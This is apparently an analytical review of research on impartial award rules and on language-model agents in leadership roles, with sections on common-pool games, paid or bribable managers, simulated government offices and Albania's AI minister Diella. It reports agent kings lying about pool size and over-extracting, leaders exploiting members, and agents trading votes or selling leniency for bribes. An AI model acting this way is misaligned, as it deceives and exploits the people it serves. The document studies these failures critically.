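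Credible Subset, a method by Kurokawa and colleagues, avoids most of the loss in quality but sometimes awards no grants. With 30 grants and seven reviews per applicant, the chance of this can reach 19%. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a paper on how to review large numbers of submissions, describes another method, PeerNomination, which gives up some exactness for accuracy. The paper recommends such rules as a defence against applicants who mark down competitors, but does not include this behaviour in its model.

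### Friends, trades and careless judges

Impartial rules remove the incentive to lie only for people who care solely about their own result. Cara's lie earned her nothing under the impartial rule for three partners, but it gave Ben an extra £75 and cost Ann £83. If Ben is her friend, she may lie for his sake. He could also pay her to lie, and like a supervisor on a fixed fee, she would have no financial reason to refuse.

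Ben can lie for Cara in return. If Cara says that Ben deserves as much as Ann, and Ben says the same of Cara, then Ben gets £375, Cara £286 and Ann £333. Ben and Cara gain £161 between them, even though neither could gain anything alone.

Olckers and Walsh report that both problems occur in practice. Entrepreneurs in India ranked friends and family higher, especially when the rankings could affect who received a business grant. Academic reviewers have traded favourable reviews, sometimes in rings where each member praises the next. No method that chooses a fixed number of winners can both perform well and prevent every kind of collusion.

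Dividing people into groups helps prevent collusion if the organiser knows who might attempt it. Under the method of Aziz and colleagues, members of the same group can't review one another or help one another by coordinating their reviews of other groups. An organiser can therefore put known friends together, but secret friends may still end up in different groups and trade favourable reviews.

Impartiality also removes any selfish reason to judge well. A reviewer gains as much from a random report as from an honest one, so if reading a proposal takes an hour, she is better off guessing.

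The National Science Foundation's trial gave reviewers a better chance of a grant if their rankings agreed with the consensus. This rewards effort, but also guessing what others will say. A reviewer who sees the value of an unusual proposal may rank it low because she expects the others to miss that value. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports that Merrifield and Saari, who devised this kind of scheme, worried that it would lead to "conservative mediocrity".

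Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, tried to reward honesty without rewarding conformity. Each partner scores each of the others and predicts what scores that person will get from everyone else. A partner earns more for giving a score that is more common than the group predicted. If half the group gives Ann a 2 but the average prediction was that a quarter would, everyone who gave her a 2 gains.

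This rule is no longer impartial, because a partner's report now affects her own share. Honesty is her best choice only if the group is large and she expects the others to be honest. Carvalho and Larson suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least 102 partners for a ten-point scale. They also assume that nobody colludes or takes side payments.

If a teacher can check the answers, she can test the judges directly. Olckers and Walsh describe a scheme in which students grade one another's assignments. The teacher grades a few herself and mixes them in with the rest, like the secret tests in Rahman's contract. Students can't tell which ones she has graded, so they have a reason to grade all of them carefully. She can't do this for a prize that depends on opinion, because there is no correct answer.

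## Language-model agents with a leader who can take from the common pool

Impartial rules work because nobody controls their own share, but developers who put one AI agent in charge of others often let it draw on the resources it oversees. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests how long a common pool lasts under such a leader by adapting the human experiment with bosses and kings into a longer game for language-model agents.

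Four agents, all running on the same language model, share a pool for up to twelve rounds. The stakes are the same as in the human common-pool game. The pool starts at $120, an ordinary agent can take up to $30 a round, and each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. After each round the remainder doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

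The group can therefore take $60 a round indefinitely. If each agent takes $15, each earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20 a round.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time. As in the human experiment, a boss or king chooses last, after seeing what the others took, and only the king may exceed the $30 limit. The other three agents are workers under a boss and peasants under a king. In the fourth version, the king first announces the size of the pool to peasants who can't see it, and he may lie.

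Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The table combines the models' results. The last column shows how much the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds fell, averaged across models.

| Version | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, out of 55 | Average rounds survived | Loss compared with equal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 52 | 11.7 | – |
| Boss | 36 | 9.5 | 34.5% |
| King | 15 | 5.0 | 72.7% |
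| King who can misreport | 7 | 3.7 | 87.3% |

The most useful comparison is between the boss and the king, who differ only in that limit. Removing it shortens the pool's life by 4.5 rounds, more than half of the total fall from 11.7 to 3.7 rounds. It also has the largest effect on the loss figures, at 38 percentage points, but adding the boss alone has almost as large an effect.

The boss's effect also varies more between models than the king's. In the six models that Borah tested first, a boss cut survival by 53% and a king by 77%. In the five added later, a boss cut it by 12% and a king by 68%.

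A boss can earn more than the workers without any extra right to take from the pool. When all four agents ran on GPT-5, the boss took about $30 a round and the workers about $9 each, so the pool survived. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 a round and each worker earns $18.75. One worker running on another model, o3, explained its restraint by predicting that the boss would take the maximum.

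### Why kings empty the pool

Even a selfish king loses money by emptying the pool early. If the peasants take $15 each, he earns $25 by taking the remaining $75, compared with $20 for taking $15. He gains $5 in that round but loses $20 in every later one, so he does better to wait until the last round.

GPT-4o agents in the role of king took modest amounts for eleven rounds and about $75 in the twelfth, and wrote that there was no longer any need to think about sustainability. Their restraint seems to have depended on having future rounds to protect.

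Other kings ignored future rounds. In one run, a GPT-4o-mini king took $72 of the $78 that the peasants had left in the first round. It correctly calculated that round's earnings, but the $6 it left was too little to keep the game going. The same model answered every question correctly in a separate test of choosing a sustainable amount. Borah's instructions gave the agents the number of months left and a formula for their earnings "this month", but did not set an explicit goal of maximising their total earnings, which may have encouraged this kind of mistake.

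The $30 limit therefore protects the peasants from the king, and the king from his own short-sightedness. GPT-5's agents earned an average of $235 each under a boss and $46 under a king.

The king's right to take from the common pool also leads peasants to overuse it before he takes anything. Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that he would take whatever they left, so they took the maximum themselves. With o4-mini, every peasant took more than a sustainable share in every round.

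Across the eleven models, Borah found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of the remaining pool that the leader took and the number of rounds the pool survived. Part of this correlation follows from the rules, because a leader who takes everything ends the game. The measure also makes a leader look greedy when the peasants have left little in the pool, since taking $30 out of $30 counts as a larger share than taking $60 out of $75.

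Kings who could misreport usually did. In the first six models, they announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. Borah had told them that the announcement didn't need to be true, which came close to inviting them to lie. When kings in these models could lie, the pool lasted only 0.7 rounds less, a difference that could be due to chance, but the king took a larger share and earnings were less equal.

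The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the results. Borah tested neutral labels on two models, one that always survived under a king and one that never did, and neither changed its behaviour much.

Borah also reports that GPT-4o's kings behaved much like human kings, taking $17.40 in the first round compared with the humans' $18.16. But the human figure leaves out the first $30 they took, so human kings took about $48 in total. The human game also had no later rounds that taking more could affect.

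### The missing leader

None of these games includes a leader who can make decisions for the group but can't take from the pool. The king's only special power over the pool is to take from it, and the boss's is to move last. Neither can set a quota, punish anyone or divide the proceeds. Comparing them shows that a smaller right to take does less harm, but it doesn't show that a leader with no such right would govern well.

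The same game could test a leader who cannot take from the common pool. This leader could set everyone else's limit and earn only a quarter of what remains, the same share as an ordinary member. Borah could then compare this leader with one who sets the same limits and can also take from the pool.

The 55 runs per version provide less evidence than that number suggests. Borah turned off most of the randomness in the models' answers, so repeated runs often came out the same. For example, all five of Llama 3.3's games under a king ended after two rounds with identical earnings. The study is better treated as eleven observations, several of which come from old models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

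Newer models can also abuse a right to take. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) simulated 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna or the larger GPT-6 Sol. Each agent could stay independent or join a group that shared a fixed cost. A group's leader could exploit individual members for private gain, and members who noticed could leave. Large groups formed, their leaders exploited members, the members left, and new groups appeared. The two models were about equally willing to lead, but Sol was more likely to start exploiting members when both faced the same decisions.

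Mukhopadhyay and colleagues explain why the threat of leaving works better in small groups. If m members share a fixed cost K, losing one of them costs the leader

K/(m − 1) − K/m = K/(m(m − 1)).

With a cost of 100, a leader with three followers loses 8.3 a round when one leaves, while a leader with nineteen loses only 0.26 and so has little reason to treat any one follower well.

### Leaders who can only propose

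Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) studied another fishing game in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer.

In the main version, eight agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons, for up to six months. The fish left each month multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. Four of the agents are permanent candidates, with personalities that range from altruistic to competitive. Every month the candidates publish policies, the other four agents vote, and everyone then decides privately how much to catch. The winner sees what each agent caught, writes a report and opens a discussion.

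These leaders also fish, but they have no special right to do so. Anyone may take up to 100 tons, and nobody enforces the leader's quotas. Rehm (2026) points out in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that the leader influences the group through the agenda and discussion, while each agent chooses its own catch. Borah's king, by contrast, has extra access to the pool but no way to persuade anyone. That could explain why the king harms the group and this leader helps it, but the games also differ in other ways. For example, Borah's agents couldn't hold discussions or replace their leader.

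The size of the improvement is uncertain. Faulkner and colleagues tested three models, with and without permission to deceive, and repeated the test on one model with groups of 20. Averaging the eight sets of results in their tables gives gains of about 43% in catch and 58% in survival time, well below the headline figures. The benefit also varied by model. When they asked for honesty, GPT-4o groups survived 4.5 months with elections and 1.9 without a leader. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups survived almost the full six months either way, but caught 213 tons with elections and only 114 without a leader.

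Some of the gain may have come from the candidates' personalities rather than from leadership. Losing candidates stayed in the group and kept fishing. In groups of eight, altruists caught an average of 1 to 5 tons a month. If the remaining fish double, each agent can take up to 6.25 tons from a full lake and the lake will still refill. The leaderless groups had no altruists. A fairer comparison would keep the same four personalities and remove only the elections.

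When Faulkner and colleagues made a competitive agent the permanent leader, the lake's fish lasted between 1 and 1.5 months on average in every setting. Under a permanent leader that cared about both its own catch and everyone else's, they lasted between 4 and 6 months, often at least as long as under elected leaders. Both kinds of leader had the same right to fish as everyone else, so a rule against special access isn't enough to protect the fish if ordinary access has no limit.

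Elections helped mainly by keeping competitive agents from becoming leader. Competitive candidates often received no votes, much as human voters in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues tended to avoid the lowest contributors. But the agents' choice was unusually easy. For example, one competitive candidate published an agenda with the heading "Self-Interest First", which a human candidate would probably leave out.

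Giving one agent binding power may not help much either. In Rehm's simulations, five agents write laws as short computer programs, which can change catch limits, impose penalties, move resources between accounts or expel members. Laws normally need a majority vote, but Rehm also tested a version in which one agent could enact them alone, on a lake too poor to feed all five. The share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. This agent also fished and could write laws about everyone's accounts, so it had several ways to benefit from its authority.

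### Agents in government offices

Governments usually try to control such temptations by dividing power between offices. In Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, language-model agents play institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court, under three structures:

- a centralised state with 21 agents, where a small leadership and a planning authority direct the economy
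- a mixed system with 23 agents, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a national labour council
- a federal system with 28 agents, modelled on the United States, with a separate executive, legislature and judiciary

The study labels these structures communist, socialist and US federal, but warns against drawing conclusions about real countries. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts. The table gives the share of runs in which Gemini found at least one case of core corruption, such as bribery, theft, fraud or favouritism.

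| Model | Centralised | Mixed | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The federal structure was not reliably cleaner. It had the lowest rate for only one model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse under it than under the other two structures. The mixed structure had the lowest average rate.

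Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except where a model is corrupt in every run. The table only weakly supports this, because rates under the mixed structure range from 0% to 100% across models, while no single model's rate differs by more than 60 percentage points between structures.

Each figure also comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had six corrupt runs out of ten under the federal structure (95% confidence interval 26% to 88%) and none out of ten under the mixed structure. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons, but the table allows 18 such comparisons, and most of the other gaps are much smaller.

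To check the AI judge, people rated 200 segments without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 82% of its findings of corruption, and it found 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that the corruption rates they report are slightly too low. That may be true of single segments, but a whole run counts as corrupt if one segment does, and each run had about 150 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean segment in 500, about a quarter of clean runs would count as corrupt. The final scores use stricter thresholds than the check did, which should reduce such errors, but the check doesn't show by how much.

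The judge also may not always have measured misconduct by the agents in office. Its instructions include, as examples of corruption, a sentence about smugglers bribing junior transport officers and another about suspicious contact between companies. An agent playing an honest auditor could write either sentence. The federal structure has an audit office and more agents than the others, so it may produce more reports of corruption without having more corrupt officials.

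## Language-model agents with a paid manager or a leader who can be bribed

Borah's kings could take from the common pool, but a leader who can't may still profit from a salary or bribes. Two studies from the second half of 2026 add such payments to the public goods game. In the first, agents campaign to become manager, and the researchers vary the manager's pay to test competition for the role. The second tests how a leader behaves when one agent leads for the whole game and the others can pay it. In both, the leader also plays, with its own tokens to contribute and an equal share of the pool.

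### A manager with a wage

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave five agents 20 tokens each per round and multiplied contributions by 1.6, as in the first public goods example above. Workers see only the total contributed. The manager sees what each agent contributed, and can then spend its own earnings, up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from a worker or gives a worker 3.

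A worker who holds back all 20 tokens gains 13.6. If the manager spends 5 tokens on punishing that worker, the worker loses 15 and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. If the worker then contributes 20 in the next round, the manager's share of the pool rises by 6.4, more than the 5 tokens it spent. Even a selfish manager therefore has some reason to punish, but it can only afford to punish two complete free-riders a round.

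The agents vote for a manager every five rounds. Before the vote, the incumbent defends its record, the candidates make speeches, and they may send one another private messages. Seyedin and colleagues compared paying the manager 5 tokens a round, paying nothing, and charging the manager 3 tokens a round. The salary adds up to 25 tokens over a term, compared with the 160 tokens a worker earns in that time if everyone contributes fully.

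The table shows how many private deals agents offered per 100 agent-rounds (one 20-round game with five agents). All agents in a group ran on the same model.

| Model | No salary | Salary of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models started offering deals once the manager's post came with a salary. Claude and Qwen had already offered them when the post was unpaid, so removing the pay did not remove the competition for it. The unpaid post still had some value because only the manager can punish, and the manager is safe from punishment.

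Deals became less common when the post cost money. Raising the charge from 3 to 5 had little effect on how many private messages the agents sent, and Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the sign of the payment matters more than its size. But they tried only one salary, so they can't say whether a bigger prize would attract more effort, as the contest model predicts. Messages are also free, so the counts measure how often agents sought support, but not what they would have given up to win.

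### What counted as a deal

Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as an exchange of votes for rewards, but their published examples fit this definition only loosely. A Qwen agent offers to contribute 10 tokens if the recipient does the same, and a Gemini example is similar. Neither mentions a vote or a favour. In Claude's example, a candidate asks for a vote and promises to reward agents that cooperate, which an honest candidate might also do. A smaller language model did part of the sorting, and nobody had checked its categories against human judgement.

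The salary probably did lead to more bargaining. It is less clear how much of this was corrupt, and Seyedin and colleagues accept that it can be hard to tell whether a deal is governance or corruption. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

The main design called for five games per condition, but some experiments had as few as two, and the results have no error estimates. If the salary condition had five games, Grok's average of 1.4 messages per game means seven messages in total, and Gemini's 7.2 means 36. Gemini's result is harder to attribute to chance.

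Two of the experiments include the same condition, with no manager and no messages, so comparing them shows roughly how much results vary between experiments. Gemini's agents contributed something 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. For DeepSeek's agents, the figures were 64% and 97%.

The results also don't show whether pay improves a manager's work. For every model, group totals over a whole game were slightly higher, by 23 to 62 tokens, under a salaried manager than under one that paid for the post. But the manager's own pay differs by 160 tokens between the two conditions. If the totals include that pay, the groups' other earnings were lower under the salaried manager.

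Having a manager also makes less difference than it first appears, because the managed groups could exchange messages too. Grok's agents contributed something in 16% of cases with neither a manager nor messages, 95% with messages alone, and 100% with both. Qwen's agents did so in 62% of cases with messages alone and 56% to 76% with both.

### Managers that nobody replaced

Groups that ran on a single model held 27 elections and never replaced an incumbent. Groups that mixed models held 48 elections and replaced the manager four times, with the post passing between Claude and Grok. The manager had no salary in any of these games, so the elections can't show whether pay helps a manager stay in office.

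Seyedin and colleagues attribute incumbents' wins to split votes. Every agent can stand and can vote for itself. Suppose the incumbent votes for itself and gets one other vote, while the remaining three agents each vote for a different challenger. The incumbent wins with two votes out of five, although most of the group wanted someone else. The list of managers alone would not show that anyone had contested the post.

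A long tenure is therefore no evidence that a manager is good or that its post is unpaid. Of the six models' groups, those run by Qwen earned the least, and they also kept their managers. In a single-model group, voters also have little to gain from replacing the manager, since every challenger is a copy of the same model.

According to the paper's abstract, leadership changes only in groups that mix models. The four changes observed are weak evidence for this, because all four would have occurred in mixed groups about one time in six even if mixing made no difference.

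Elections worked better in Faulkner and colleagues' fishing game, where groups with elected leaders caught 16.7% more than groups with permanent leaders. Voters in that game could tell the candidates apart by their policies and were not candidates themselves.

How much a model contributed as a player did not always predict how well it managed. Grok contributed little when left alone, yet groups with Grok managers earned almost as much as those with Claude managers. GPT-4o contributed reliably, but groups under its managers usually ranked fifth of six. In the human experiment by Hamman and colleagues, by contrast, the lowest contributors were the worst allocators. But most of the AI managers led copies of themselves, so their rankings partly reflect how the workers behaved.

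To separate the manager's effect from the workers', Seyedin and colleagues put managers in charge of workers running on a different model, with two games per pairing. Qwen workers contributed something in 91% to 95% of cases under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managers. Claude workers always contributed, but gave about 20 tokens under a Grok manager and only 10 under a Qwen manager. The manager seems to have had more effect on how much willing workers gave than on whether unwilling workers gave anything.

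### A leader whom members can pay

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) adapts the human bribery game of Muthukrishna and colleagues. Five agents play for 15 rounds and receive 10 points each per round. Each game multiplies contributions by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. One agent leads throughout, without a salary, and cannot be removed. After each round of contributions, the leader can fine the others up to a total limit. Fining takes no points from the leader, but the fined points disappear, so a fine makes the group poorer unless it raises later contributions.

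The 4,320 games came in three versions:

- payments forbidden
- payments allowed, so that members can offer points to the leader or to one another, with a short private note
- payments allowed, with one member that the researchers programmed to contribute nothing and offer the leader one point every round

The first version is close to the kind of leader that Borah's games don't include. It has binding power but can't take from the pool, draw a salary or accept a bribe. Its one private benefit is that nobody can fine it for free-riding.

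The researchers told every agent to maximise its own earnings. One set of leaders received only that instruction. The researchers told a second set that they were also responsible for the group's total earnings, and a third set to put the group's earnings first if the two goals conflicted.

All the agents in a game ran on either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, both cheap models. Luna roughly matches the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends Haiku for high-volume work and as a subagent. Developers may well use such models to fill out a large team, but stronger models could behave differently.

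The table shows the group's average earnings per round when the leader's decisions were private. A group earns 50 if nobody contributes and nobody pays a fine. It would earn 125 on average across the three multipliers if everyone contributed in full.

| Model and leader's goal | Payments forbidden | Payments allowed | Constant free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 |
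| Luna, own and group | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| Luna, group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 |
| Haiku, own and group | 75.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| Haiku, group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 |

Allowing payments cut earnings in Luna's groups by 8.4%, 5.9% and 5.5%, in the order of the table. Earnings in Haiku's groups fell 11.5% under leaders whose only goal was their own earnings. The other two falls in Haiku's groups, both 3.7%, could be due to chance.

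Luna's groups lost a further 15% to 19% when the constant free-rider was added. Haiku's groups lost about 17%, except under leaders that put the group first, where they lost 2.6%, which could be due to chance.

A group unavoidably loses some earnings when one member stops contributing. With five players and a multiplier of 2.5, each contributed point returns half a point to every player. If one member withholds 5 points, every player loses 2.5, but the free-rider keeps the 5, so the average loss is 1.5 per player. After subtracting this unavoidable loss, Baltaji and Varshney found that Luna's groups still lost between 2% and 9% of their earnings. The other members had therefore added to the loss by reacting to the free-rider in ways that lowered their contributions or increased their losses from fines.

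### Leniency for less than it costs

Luna leaders fined free-riders less if they offered payment. Under leaders that pursued only their own earnings, the average fine for contributing nothing was 7.7 points for members that offered no payment and 1.8 for those that did. The corresponding fines were 2.1 and 0.4 under leaders that also had the goal of serving the group, and 2.3 and 0.7 under leaders that put the group first. The instruction to serve the group reduced all fines, but members that offered payment were still fined less.

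A free-rider who keeps all 10 points gains 7, 5 or 3 points, depending on the multiplier. A fine of 7.7 points cancels that gain in every case, but a one-point bribe and a fine of 1.8 total only 2.8 points, which leaves the free-rider ahead in every case. These are averages over games with different multipliers and limits on fines, but they show that a small bribe was enough to weaken enforcement.

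The leader also loses from the exchange. If a fine would have made the member contribute 10 points, a lenient leader gives up 3, 5 or 7 points in returns for a one-point bribe. Under Becker and Stigler's bribery threshold, an unpaid leader that nobody can dismiss should accept any bribe, but accepting did not oblige it to be lenient. A purely selfish leader would have taken the point and fined the member anyway, whereas Luna's leaders behaved more as if they were returning a favour.

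Members chose whether to pay, so those that paid may have differed from the rest in other ways. When decisions were private, paying members received lower fines than non-paying members at every level of contribution, which makes it less likely that such differences explain the lower fines.

It is harder to show that bribery caused the fall in group earnings. When the constant free-rider was present and decisions were private, ordinary members offered Luna leaders an average of at most 0.05 points a round. The smallest possible offer is one point, so they made offers in at most one round in twenty. Baltaji and Varshney say offers were similar without the free-rider.

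If each of those offers replaced an average contribution of 7.5 points, contributions would fall by less than 0.4 points on average. They fell by 1.2 points under self-interested Luna leaders when the researchers allowed payments, so most of that fall must have another cause.

Haiku's results support this. Members of its groups hardly ever offered the leader anything, yet one set of those groups lost more than any set of Luna's. Members in this version could also pay one another, so the leader's temptations were not the only thing that changed. A cleaner test would allow payments only to the leader.

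### When everyone can see the bribes

In half of the games, Baltaji and Varshney disclosed every member's past contributions, fines and offers to the leader, and whether the leader had accepted each offer. The notes stayed private, as did any offers between ordinary members. The table shows how disclosure changed group earnings. The first column is calculated from the study's averages.

| Model and leader's goal | Payments forbidden | Payments allowed | Constant free-rider |
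|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | +6.4% | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| Luna, own and group | +4.5% | −1.5% | −12.4% |
| Luna, group first | +1.2% | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| Haiku, own earnings | −1.7% | +3.7% | −4.5% |
| Haiku, own and group | −1.4% | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Haiku, group first | +6.7% | +9.1% | −8.6% |

With payments allowed, only the fall of 7.3% and the rise of 9.1% are statistically significant. With the constant free-rider, every fall is statistically significant except Luna's 3.5%. Disclosure therefore did the most harm when it revealed a member that was openly refusing to contribute.

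In Luna's groups with self-interested leaders, disclosing the free-rider's record cut other members' contributions from 6.3 points to 3.2 and raised their offers to the leader about ninefold. Members could now see that a one-point offer secured leniency. UBC Psychology's *Less is best when it comes to transparency on corruption*, an article on the human bribery game, asks whether transparency might "merely reveal the price of the bribe".

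The agents may also have been copying one another. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents into groups with arbitrary labels and controlled what they saw other members do in a point-sharing game. Agents favoured their own group after seeing its members favour one another, showed almost no favouritism after seeing equal treatment, and favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. This held for all 15 models in that test. The study tested favouritism rather than bribery, but an agent that copies the conduct it observes may not treat a record of bribes as a warning.

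Haiku's groups fit the copying explanation better than the price explanation. Disclosure lowered their earnings even though the leaders fined the free-rider and the other members offered the leaders almost nothing. Seeing someone refuse to contribute may have been enough to lower earnings. Baltaji and Varshney suggest testing selective disclosure, which could separate the effect of seeing other members' conduct from the effect of seeing the leader's.

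In the manager game, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents broke none of their public promises to contribute when everyone could see each punishment and the manager's reason for it. The three models broke 2% to 4% of their promises when punished agents did not learn who had punished them or why. Openness seemed to help, but Seyedin and colleagues warn against reading much into differences this small. If the effect is real, it may depend on what the record contains, because the record in the manager game showed free-riders losing tokens, while Luna's showed them paying to escape punishment.

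### Honest enforcement and well-judged enforcement

Baltaji and Varshney distinguish enforcement integrity from enforcement calibration. A leader has integrity if private gain doesn't affect its fines. Its fines are well calibrated if they raise contributions enough to justify the points they destroy.

Suppose the multiplier is 2.5, so each contributed point adds 1.5 to the group's total earnings. If a fine of 6 makes a member contribute 10 in the next round, the group loses 6 and gains 15. The same fine is a pure loss if the member would have contributed anyway. Fining the programmed free-rider, which can't respond, is also a pure loss unless the fine deters somebody else.

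Members rarely tried to pay Haiku's leaders, and the leaders usually fined those that did no less than other members. But when the researchers allowed payments, the self-interested leaders raised fines by 26%, including on members that had offered nothing, and contributions fell by 16%. When decisions were private, average fines rose by 64% and 45% under two of the three kinds of leader after the constant free-rider arrived.

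Baltaji and Varshney describe Haiku's failure as excessive punishment, but its leaders with instructions to put the group first seem to have had a different problem. They may have adopted that goal without being able to achieve it. Even with payments forbidden, their members contributed only 2.1 points out of 10, compared with 6.2 under self-interested leaders, and their groups earned about a fifth less. Fines alone can't explain earnings that low, because members put so little into the pool. Luna's groups earned slightly more under the same instruction.

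A ban on payments would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would stop Luna's leaders from selling leniency, but even without payments or disclosure, no set of groups averaged more than 97 of a possible 125 points. Haiku's leaders were offered few bribes, so a ban would do little to improve their judgement.

Here the same rules produced leniency in exchange for payment with one model and almost no payments with the other. This also complicates Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's conclusion that the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model.

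People also have trouble with calibration. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 7,100 people under 360 sets of rules. Players could punish one another at a cost to themselves. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But average group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes fully.

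The effect of punishment in individual games often differed greatly from the average. In a second wave, which repeated each set of rules 8 to 12 times, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could talk to one another. No single size of fine is likely to suit every group, so a leader has to learn how its own members respond.

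Language-model agents may respond less to fines than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared agents with the participants in a human experiment on *peer punishment*, in which any player can fine any other. Peer punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round. A leader that expects agents to react to fines as people do could easily fine too much.

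A rule can replace the leader's discretion. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulated markets and a fishery where agents could report one another for misconduct. Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent from the game. There was no leader to bribe, but badly behaved agents filed false reports to remove competitors. In two of the three settings, well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others.

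Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its whole record, with penalties that grew each time it misbehaved, to separate occasional mistakes from systematic abuse. At the same rate of removing bad agents, their best rule wrongly removed half as many good ones. No version was best in every setting, so designers also have to judge how severe a rule should be, but they can test it before any agent has a reason to pay for leniency.

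## Giving an AI agent authority over shared resources

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI program called Diella would oversee public procurement, the contracts a government awards to private firms. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reported that he said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Diella has no salary, relatives or bank account, so it seems better suited than any podestà to an authority role without private benefit.

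### Albania's AI minister

So far, Diella seems to decide very little. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's public services website. A month after Rama's announcement, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, relaying a New York Times report from January 2026, says that in practice it helps people apply for government services online. The article also cites experts who credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial decisions on tenders, but later government statements describe its work on tenders as still to come.

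In one of those statements, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama says that Diella will compile a file on each bidder from more than 40 public registers and supervise how officials write specifications, set price ceilings and evaluate bids. He says people will still make the decisions. Another of the agency's statements, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. In November 2026, 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella.

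According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI also runs it. A presidential decree makes Rama responsible for its creation and operation. DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people who supervise it. DW later reported that an actor, Anila Bisha, has sued for €1 million in damages over the use of her face and voice for Diella's avatar. The government denies misusing her likeness.

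Prosecutors are now investigating AKSHI itself for corruption. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) describes measures against eight people in December 2025, including the agency's director and deputy director. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) says the investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials chose the winners in advance and that rivals who challenged the results faced threats and violence.

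According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They had charged both officials by August 2026 but had not indicted anyone. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court later overturned part of the decision. In October, Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported that the investigation was continuing and that the former director had to report to prosecutors twice a month.

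The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella to rig one. But the case suggests that if such a program awarded contracts, firms that couldn't bribe the program would bribe the people who write its instructions, choose its data or draft the specification it applies. The private benefit would then go to the people who control the program, and anyone who wanted it would compete for their jobs instead.

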